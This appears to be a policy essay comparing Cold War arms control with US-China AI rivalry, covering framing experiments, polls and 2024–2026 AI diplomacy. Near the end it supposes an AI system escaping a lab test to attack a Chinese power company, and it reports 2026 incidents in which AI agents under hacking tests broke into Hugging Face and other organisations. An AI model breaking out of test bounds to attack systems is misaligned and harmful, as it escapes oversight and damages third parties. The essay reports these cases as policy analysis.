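A government review that year had found that germ weapons were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield and added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. They were also fairly cheap to make, so by improving them, the United States might show weaker countries how to threaten it. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons anyway.

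Nixon also had domestic political reasons for the decision. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah after a test of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Congress and the public were uneasy about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. By giving up germ weapons, Nixon could satisfy some critics and still use tear gas and herbicides in the war.

In his public statement, Nixon said humanity already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction" and warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics. He may well have believed this technology framing, but his government had already concluded that it had little use for the weapons.

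The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The convention doesn't provide for inspections, but a country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In 1946 the veto had been one of the main obstacles to a deal on controlling atomic weapons. American officials could accept the veto in 1972 because they expected to lose little if another country cheated.

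The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale. Soon after signing, it expanded its program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

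Even this discovery did not lead to inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite two historians of the Soviet program, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who write that in 1991 the United States opposed stronger monitoring, mainly to protect its own work on defenses against biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention was still worth having, because it gave countries without biological weapons a reason not to acquire them and made possession illegitimate. But of the two superpowers, only the United States complied, and it had ended its weapons program before the convention was signed.

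### Comparing the cases

The table compares the two failures and the two partial successes.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Test ban, 1963 | Biological weapons, 1969–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value of what states would give up** | Very high | Expected to be very high | Modest, since underground tests could continue | Low for nuclear powers, in Washington's view |
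| **Checking** | International control of mines and plants | Tests detectable from a distance, earlier work not | Possible without inspectors | Very difficult, and not required |
| **Public fear** | Widespread | Limited, because most of the debate was secret | Strong, especially about fallout | Moderate, and partly about chemical weapons |
| **Recent crisis** | The atomic bombing of Japan | The first Soviet atomic test | The Cuban missile crisis | None of similar size |
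| **Leaders' interest in a limit** | Truman's was conditional, Stalin's doubtful | Truman chose to build | Strong on both sides | Strong in Washington, false in Moscow |
| **Result** | No agreement | Both sides built it | Testing moved underground | A ban that Moscow broke |

A weapon's military value fits the results best, since governments tended to refuse limits that made them give up a lot of what they wanted. But the great powers limited battleships between the world wars even though they thought them extremely valuable, and SALT I and the 1987 INF Treaty covered missiles that both sides took seriously. In all these agreements, each side could check on the other without revealing too many of its own secrets.

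Rivals have limited valuable weapons when they could see them. They have also agreed to ban a weapon they could not see, with little protection against cheating, when at least one of them thought it nearly worthless. Advanced AI fits neither case well, because governments expect it to be extremely valuable and can see only part of it. Satellites can spot the largest data centers but not better algorithms.

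Public fear and recent crises are less reliable signs that rivals will limit a weapon. Americans were frightened of the bomb in 1946, but their fear did not produce an agreement. The Soviet test of 1949 was a severe shock, but it showed Americans that their rival had gained on them, and Washington responded by building a bigger bomb. The Cuban crisis of 1962, also a severe shock, helped bring about a treaty after leaders on both sides saw how easily they could all be killed.

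### Does framing explain anything more?

Judging by these cases, talk of a danger to humanity is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Baruch used it forcefully and did not get an agreement. The naval treaties owed more to the cost of battleships than to fear for humanity. Nixon spoke of the danger to humanity after a review had found biological weapons to be of little use.

The test ban seems to be stronger evidence that framing affects whether rivals limit a weapon. Fallout was dangerous no matter who caused it, and the treaty stopped the tests that spread it while allowing most of the tests that weapon designers needed. Public fear could explain that result, but so could Coe and Vaynman's theory, because the tests that spread fallout around the world were also the ones that each side could detect without inspectors. One treaty is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

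The other factors explain less about the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a limit that did not need inspectors, though a rival could have made a lot of progress in secret before its first test. In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, urged the government to postpone its first test and seek an agreement not to test such bombs. Washington tried neither idea. Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb. If he had thought of it mainly as a danger to everyone, he would have had a reason to ask whether they would agree not to build it. If Sakharov was right about Stalin, they would have refused, so the focus on the rival may have kept Washington from seeking a limit without changing the result.

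The comparison may also understate the influence of warnings, because it treats public fear and leaders' interest as separate causes. Scientists who campaigned against the tests taught people about fallout, and the fear they spread contributed to Kennedy's interest in a treaty. But the campaigners of the 1950s could cite strontium in milk, while those of 1946 were asking governments to act on a war that had not happened.

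Lewis-Jones argues that states will protect humanity only when they see doing so as part of their own national security. Kennedy could tell Americans that the test ban would protect their own children from fallout, and Nixon could tell his generals that they were giving up a weapon they did not need. In 1946, however, neither Truman nor Stalin believed his country would be safer if it gave up the bomb first.

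## Does the choice of words change what people want done?

Arms control negotiations have differed in the weapons involved, the means of checking on a rival and the public arguments, so it is hard to tell how much the arguments mattered. Experiments can isolate their effect better by describing the same technology to similar groups of people in different words, then asking each group what its government should do.

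### An early experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, a report from the Center for the Governance of AI, or GovAI (2019). The polling company YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults and kept 2,000 who together matched the population in age, gender, race and education. All of them read that leading analysts saw an "AI arms race" beginning between the United States and China. The survey then put each person at random into one of four groups:

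- The control group read nothing more.
- The nationalism group read that some military and technology leaders wanted much more government spending on AI to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo that compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war risks group read that the two countries might rush to deploy military AI they did not understand, with catastrophic accidents as a possible result. Elon Musk then warned that competition over AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.
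- The common humanity group read the same warning about accidents, followed by the physicist Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. Hawking said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world."

Everyone then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might make the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

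| Text added | Agree with investing | Disagree with investing | Agree with cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% |
| Nationalism | 48% | 17% | 46% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% |

Only the war risks message had a clear effect, and only on investment. In the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe report that it lowered agreement by 27 percent, based on a fall in the average score from about 0.61 to 0.45. On a 1-to-5 scale, the same change would have been a fall of less than 5 percent. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

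The nationalism message, the rival framing, did not increase support for military spending, possibly because all participants had already read an introduction about a race. No group answered the questions without that introduction, so the experiment cannot show whether talk of a race changes opinion.

The war risks and common humanity messages differed only in the closing quotation. Musk's was about a war between nations, while Hawking's ended hopefully, and people may also have trusted one man more than the other. With about 500 people in each group, chance could explain part of the difference in responses.

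Many respondents did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. In the war risks group it was −0.12, so that group was slightly more inclined to see a conflict. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing longer messages, such as opinion articles or videos, that explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

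### What have newer experiments tested?

The 2018 survey came more than four years before ChatGPT, so respondents were judging a technology that most of them had hardly encountered. There seems to be no recent experiment comparing how warnings about China and warnings about extinction affect people's views on spending, regulation and treaties.

The closest recent study is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. Respondents judged proposals with randomly varied features, which showed how much each feature mattered to them. On average, they preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation. The preference for international regulation was modest for AI in workplaces and policing, and stronger for military AI.

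This counts against the idea that any mention of military uses makes people want their own country to act alone. But a label such as "military AI" is much milder than a story about an enemy, and people who support international rules in general may not want to give up an advantage to a particular rival.

Other experiments show that a description of AI can affect which policies people support. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's environmental effects. People who read a positive message became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The study did not address security, so it shows only that such effects are possible.

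An older experiment on autonomous weapons produced a larger difference. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, 61 percent of Americans in a 2015 survey supported these weapons when told they would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives. Support was 41 percent when respondents were told the weapons were offensive and no more effective. The descriptions differed in what the weapons could do as well as in how they sounded, so the gap may partly reflect a reasonable preference for weapons that work better.

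There is less evidence about warnings of mass death. In another part of the 2018 survey, each person rated how important it was to manage five of 13 problems with AI. The lowest average rating, 2.47 out of 3, went to failures of critical AI systems, which the survey said might kill 10 percent or more of all humans. Data privacy received the highest, 2.62. The gap is small, and respondents also thought the failures were less likely than privacy problems to affect many Americans.

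### What do voters choose when they can't have both?

In recent polls, Americans say they want their country to lead in AI. RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in the spring of 2025 for *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). Asked to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, 37 percent gave it a 10 and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Their ratings of concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical, with 38 percent choosing 10 and 72 percent at least 6.

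People who knew more about AI applications thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China. RAND concludes that concern about Chinese leadership comes from people's broader views of China, not from fears about AI in particular. If so, a speaker who mentions China is appealing to a concern the audience already has, and may need to explain little about the technology.

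RAND also presents its results as agreement with the White House's call for "global AI dominance", although its questions did not mention any downside of leading. The wording of the answer options matters too. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent considered American leadership extremely or very important, which looks much less like a consensus than RAND's 72 percent. The surveys were a year apart, so opinion may also have changed.

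Three times as many of Pew's respondents said China was ahead in AI as said the United States was, though many were unsure. The 2018 survey had found a weaker version of this belief. In one group, 53 percent rated Chinese AI research above average or best in the world, and in a separate group, 46 percent said the same of American research. Zhang and Dafoe warned then that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. The 2025 figures Abiri cites still showed American models slightly ahead.

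Results differ in polls that do mention a drawback. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, although they were less favorable than Democrats. In a poll of 2,299 voters a year earlier, a majority had also preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

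But most voters in that earlier poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. They resemble the people in 2018 who wanted both military investment and cooperation. A politician who favors racing and one who favors regulation can each cite a majority, depending on whether the question makes voters choose between the two.

These polls also asked voters to accept a fairly mild risk, that the United States might lose a lead in AI. The result might have been different if the question had said that China could use this lead to dominate the world, as Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a race claim.

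Some polls come from groups with a stake in the answer. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey in which limits on AI were more popular than American technological leadership. The Human Artistry Campaign, which paid for the survey, represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. In 2024 TIME reported on a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which most voters were skeptical of the case for racing China without domestic regulation. Change Research got a similar result, which makes these findings more believable, but a sponsor can still choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicize.

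### Which words are in use?

A message tested in a survey matters less if people rarely encounter it elsewhere. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured how often American news sources used four ways of talking about AI between 2012 and 2020. Of the 7.9 million articles searched, 125,567 mentioned AI.

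| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 |
| World Without Work | Machines replacing workers | 688 | 301 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creating enormous wealth | 670 | 337 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that attack without human supervision | 480 | 96 |

The Competition frame is closest to the rival framing, and the Killer Robots frame is closest to the technology framing. They were almost equally common in 2015, when activists were campaigning against autonomous weapons. By 2020 the Competition frame was more than seven times as common. Imbrie and colleagues think this shift could make it harder for countries to cooperate on testing and safety, but they did not study how readers reacted.

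A computer counted the Competition frame whenever a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so even an article denying an arms race could count. The frame also covers business competition. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, used it most, accounting for 380 of the 1,702 cases. Only 2.6 percent of the articles about AI used any of the four frames, and much of the rest was ordinary reporting about companies.

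The vocabularies of threat and risk are more clearly divided in the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied, which include CNN and New York Times articles, government documents and statements by experts. The table shows how often two of the study's 30 tags occurred together.

| Tag | Total uses | Together with "regulation" | Together with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
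| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Passages about an adversary almost never discussed regulation, while passages about risk did so fairly often. That would be expected if talk of an adversary directs attention to military strength and away from rules, but the institutions' different mandates could also explain the pattern. The two researchers also chose which texts to include. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study and has an interest in how governments respond to these risks.

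### Do officials react as the public does?

The survey experiments measured opinions right after people read a short text. In a real debate, people hear the same message for months, along with replies from the other side, so the effect could fade or grow. Even a lasting change in voters' opinions might not change a government's decisions about missiles or treaties.

Voters seem to have little influence on AI policy. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), a study of how AI issues reach the American political agenda, found that the public had no special role in drawing policymakers' attention to the ethics of AI, and had influence only when it discussed AI's economic side. The dissertation *Setting the Agenda for AI* concludes that experts mostly drive the agenda. Policymakers discuss AI's ethical problems, but partly in terms of economic growth or competition with other countries.

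*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the best experiment on politicians. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Engagement was 34 percent higher for stories than for the control group, and 28 percent higher for expert information.

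State legislators engaged as much with messages about ethics as with messages about the economy. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own summary, adds that economic competitiveness and ethical harm appealed equally to both parties. This suggests that politicians will pay attention to AI for more than one reason. But none of the messages presented AI as a military threat, and engaging with an email does not show support for a bill. State legislators also do not negotiate treaties or decide how many weapons to buy.

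Other studies of officials measure attitudes without testing how different messages affect them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation rose between 2022 and 2023 and was lower among Republicans. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so events may have done more than arguments to change these officials' minds. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) covers only 129 legislators, from 44 states.

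The evidence on national security officials in Washington is mostly anecdotal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, who says that attaching the word "China" to a proposal helps get things done there. It also reports that after ChatGPT's release, the idea became popular in policy circles that the first country to build very powerful AI would gain lasting dominance. Neither observation shows what officials would have done if they had heard a different argument. An experiment would be difficult because few people make these decisions, and they can consult intelligence reports and advisers as well as anything a researcher sends them.

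## What have the United States and China done since AI became a security matter?

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Officials and defense contractors in Washington noticed immediately, and both governments have treated AI as a security matter since. Their actions over the next nine years are better evidence than survey answers of how officials respond to a threat narrative. But those actions are harder to interpret, because officials were also reacting to markets, elections and trade disputes.

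### From China's plan to the chip controls

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race with China began with the 2017 plan. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the contest as at least as important as the space race. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In February 2019, President Trump ordered federal agencies to prioritize AI research to preserve the United States' lead.

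Some companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation, while defense companies cited it to seek more government spending. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after a consultancy had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, the country would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepared data for training AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

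In 2021 the national security commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with AI companies and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a much smaller increase than the commission wanted. The export controls followed in October 2022.

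Some of the people behind those controls first became interested in AI because they feared the technology. Transformer, citing a WIRED investigation, names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before working for the commission and later in the White House. His career shows how officials who worry about AI itself can end up supporting policies against a particular country. They may believe that the country is less careful, or find that their colleagues will accept only a policy against a rival.

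### What followed the later warnings?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its crash program to build artificial general intelligence, but Congress did not create one. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program that gives scientists AI tools and computing power. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The program is meant to speed up scientific research, a more modest goal than beating China to a machine with human-level abilities.

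DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan for American "dominance" in AI. Technology shares did not crash until January 27, when investors took in how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have built its models. Trump called the news a wake-up call. He had already promised during his campaign to turn away from Biden's rules, so DeepSeek can't have caused that change, but it gave supporters of deregulation a new argument.

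The plan, *Winning the Race*, came out in July 2025 and called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and exports of American AI to friendly countries. Trump signed three orders the same day, including one to speed up data center permits and another to promote AI exports. In December, again citing a race with adversaries, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Congress had refused to block those laws a few months earlier, so he was pursuing part of that goal without its approval.

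*Winning the Race* also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks and to fund research on making AI easier to understand and control. Officials who accept the rival framing can still support some safety measures, though they seem to prefer the ones that don't slow American companies down.

The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed the risks of imperfect alignment. That judgment is close to the trade between safety and speed in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Hegseth also told officials to buy AI models on terms that allow any lawful use. The very large budget request for autonomous warfare followed in April. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent*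 (Frudd, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times.

### Did companies sell Washington the story?

The day after Trump's inauguration, Wang told the president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". In an earlier essay against safety regulation, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2024 that a group of democracies should build AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they need, and offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they became more democratic.

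These people stood to gain. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and whose chief executive also warned about China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Companies that opposed regulation got less of it. But Transformer accepts that some advocates believed what they said, and its evidence shows mostly that companies promoted the story and then benefited, not what officials would have done without the promotion.

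The article also has less independent support than it may seem. It draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work is also the basis for the claim that Americans invented the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, funded two think tanks that helped shape Biden's chip policy. The article discloses this funding and still criticizes the policy.

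Washington's restrictions on chip exports cost Nvidia much of its business in China, which suggests that companies did not simply write the policy. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes a cabinet still divided over chip sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored selling American chips to China, as did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Both sides say that the United States must win. They seem to share this goal because they see AI as a race, and companies and officials are left to fight over how to win it.

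The threat narrative also reflects a real rivalry. China's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and called for the armed forces and civilian industry to share the technology. In a 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government predicted a shift to "intelligent" warfare. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

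None of this shows that China was racing to build superintelligence. A country can want strong industries and faster military planning without expecting one machine to decide everything. There is good evidence that the two countries are competing in industry and military planning, but American companies and officials have often used it to support claims about a race to superintelligence, for which the evidence is still thin.

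### How China describes its aims

China's diplomats mostly frame AI as a technology issue. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When he visited the White House that September, he proposed that the two countries continue their talks and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account of the meeting, cited in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

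After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In a 2023 proposal for global AI governance, the Chinese government insisted that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and objected to barriers that stop them. Neither statement offers to slow development. A general limit on training would take away part of the right China claims for all countries. A limit on chips for China alone looks to Beijing like an attempt to hold it down, whatever reason Washington gives.

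Each side also sees the other's interest in safety as a sign of weakness. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. Trump told reporters the opposite as the summit ended: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Both views may contain some truth, since a country that falls behind has a reason to ask for a pause. They also make restraint harder to propose, because the country that proposes it appears to admit it is losing.

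Trump added that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two. Aschenbrenner had argued for a lead because the country holding it could spend some months on safety without falling behind. Trump drew a different conclusion, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was talking about sharing technology, not testing it, but he also said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Futerman predicted that a government would use a lead this way.

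Some Chinese specialists fear an accident between the two countries more than defeat. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that either government could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for a deliberate escalation. A scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests narrow steps such as exchanges on how to test models, joint exercises and a way to report incidents. By late 2026 the governments had taken up two of her suggestions, at least formally.

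China is also starting to worry about who gets its own models. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that Beijing has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. China may therefore adopt its own controls for reasons similar to Washington's, even as it objects to the American ones.

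### The first talks and the nuclear statement of 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss the risks of AI in May 2024, in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the talks as one more way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate. The American side, led by the White House's National Security Council and the State Department, saw them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

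In August 2024 China's foreign policy chief, Wang Yi, met Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese account of the meeting pointed to a second round of intergovernmental talks on AI (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024). That round did not take place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while the technology advanced so fast.

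Biden and Xi did reach one agreement, affirming in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and American summaries of the meeting match on this point. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, so the main change was that China joined them.

The statement required neither side to give up much, since no leader is known to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons. It also left out harder cases, such as a president who makes the final decision but relies on AI to determine whether missiles are coming, with a few minutes to accept or reject its answer. Neither government offered to let the other inspect its command system, because nuclear states guard those systems too closely to open them to a rival.

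### The summits of May and September 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. The two leaders agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). They also agreed that their governments would discuss AI. According to The Wire China, American media had reported three AI topics for the summit: unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Unexpected behavior and misuse by non-state groups are dangers regardless of which country is ahead in AI.

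Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to keep powerful models out of the hands of such groups and could begin within four to eight weeks (Quartz (2026)). They took about four months to begin. China wanted technical talks rather than political ones, but the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

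Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced that they would hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together. They match closely, but the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while China called them the "AI Dialogue". The American text also promised another exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text said "in" November.

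The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government did not use it in its text. This difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports that the leaders agreed on something, even though the term itself is unimportant.

On November 10 Bessent said he wanted and expected the two countries to use the new dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods could be useful even to governments that distrust each other, because a laboratory can use a good test without revealing its model. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes'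 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Those details matter in an emergency. Suppose an AI system in an American laboratory escapes from a test and attacks a Chinese power company. If the laboratory takes four days to tell Washington, and Washington takes another two to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, China may have blamed the American military by then. The other side also has to believe the warning for it to help, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the same channel to call it an accident.

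### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

The leaders met again on November 19, 2026, in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the television network CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. Describing it, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

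A promise that humans will take part in every military decision would prevent either country from using a drone that chooses its own target, while a promise that humans will approve only the launch of a major operation would let a general order an attack and then leave thousands of drones to choose targets for a month. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the same question of whether a commander would approve a whole operation or each strike, and notes that the American government has not answered it.

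China's account was more cautious. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Foreign Ministry's summary did not mention limits on military systems. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

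Bessent may still have been telling the truth. Leaders often agree on things in conversation that their staffs leave out of the official summary, and his account is consistent with Xi's general remark about human control. But the two governments have recorded less together about Shenzhen than about Lima, where both wrote down what they had agreed on a narrower subject.

On the day of the meeting, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people had to watch. A day later, in Washington, he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". He explained, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

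The two statements can be reconciled, because Trump rejected rules that the rest of the world would help write, not an arrangement between the United States and China. He considers them the only serious competitors, and said in the same press conference that no other country was close. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Trump also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", so he was offering to cooperate with China on safety while telling Americans that China must lose.

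### Agreed words and verified limits

The table lists what the two countries have agreed, who has said so, and what anyone could check.

| Date | Agreed words | Who recorded them | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments | Nothing |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Both governments | The first session took place in September |
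| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and another round of talks | Both governments | Little, until the governments publish how the channel works |
| November 19, 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent. China mentioned only human control of AI in general | Nothing |
| November 20, 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Nothing |

None of these commitments limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, how many chips it may use or how quickly it may develop AI. The leaders of both countries have spoken of a danger to everyone, but they have not yet taken what the Copenhagen School would count as an exceptional measure against it.

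The promise about military decisions would be hard to verify even if the governments wrote it down. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos, but not to check whether an officer approved a target. The same drone can work with or without a human operator, and a software update could end human control overnight. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance.

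Human approval can also become a formality. Liao warned that under the pressure of war, commanders may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer who has ten seconds to judge each of several hundred targets controls few of the decisions they take part in.

Like the 2024 statement, this promise requires little change from armed forces that already expect people to order their major operations. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 called for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Neither side has to cancel a weapon, and, as with Nixon's decision on biological weapons, the military loses little that it wanted. An agreement on small, fast drones would be a better test of restraint, because both militaries want these drones and speed is the drones' main advantage.

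Still, a vague promise can lead to a more precise one. Officials can now ask each other about the promise, and a general who wants to automate an entire campaign may have to justify contradicting his president's assurance to a foreign leader.

### What happened after Shenzhen?

In early December, relations between the two countries were calm but not friendly. On December 1, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). He also insisted on a favorable balance of power in Asia. In November, officers from the two countries had met in Washington and Shanghai to discuss how to avoid crises and dangerous encounters at sea.

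The two militaries were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, which China had announced after the September summit. Progress was slow, partly because American officials disagreed with one another. The memorandum is not specifically about AI, but a government whose officials can't agree on how ships and aircraft should avoid each other will also have trouble agreeing on autonomous weapons.

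On December 4 Guo accused the United States of using export controls to create a "technological iron curtain". The latest American restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, and Alibaba was training the next version of its main model on its own chips.

It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at a summit in Miami later in December.

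### What moved the governments?

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are the most obvious explanation for the new talks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. Prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules in the following weeks.

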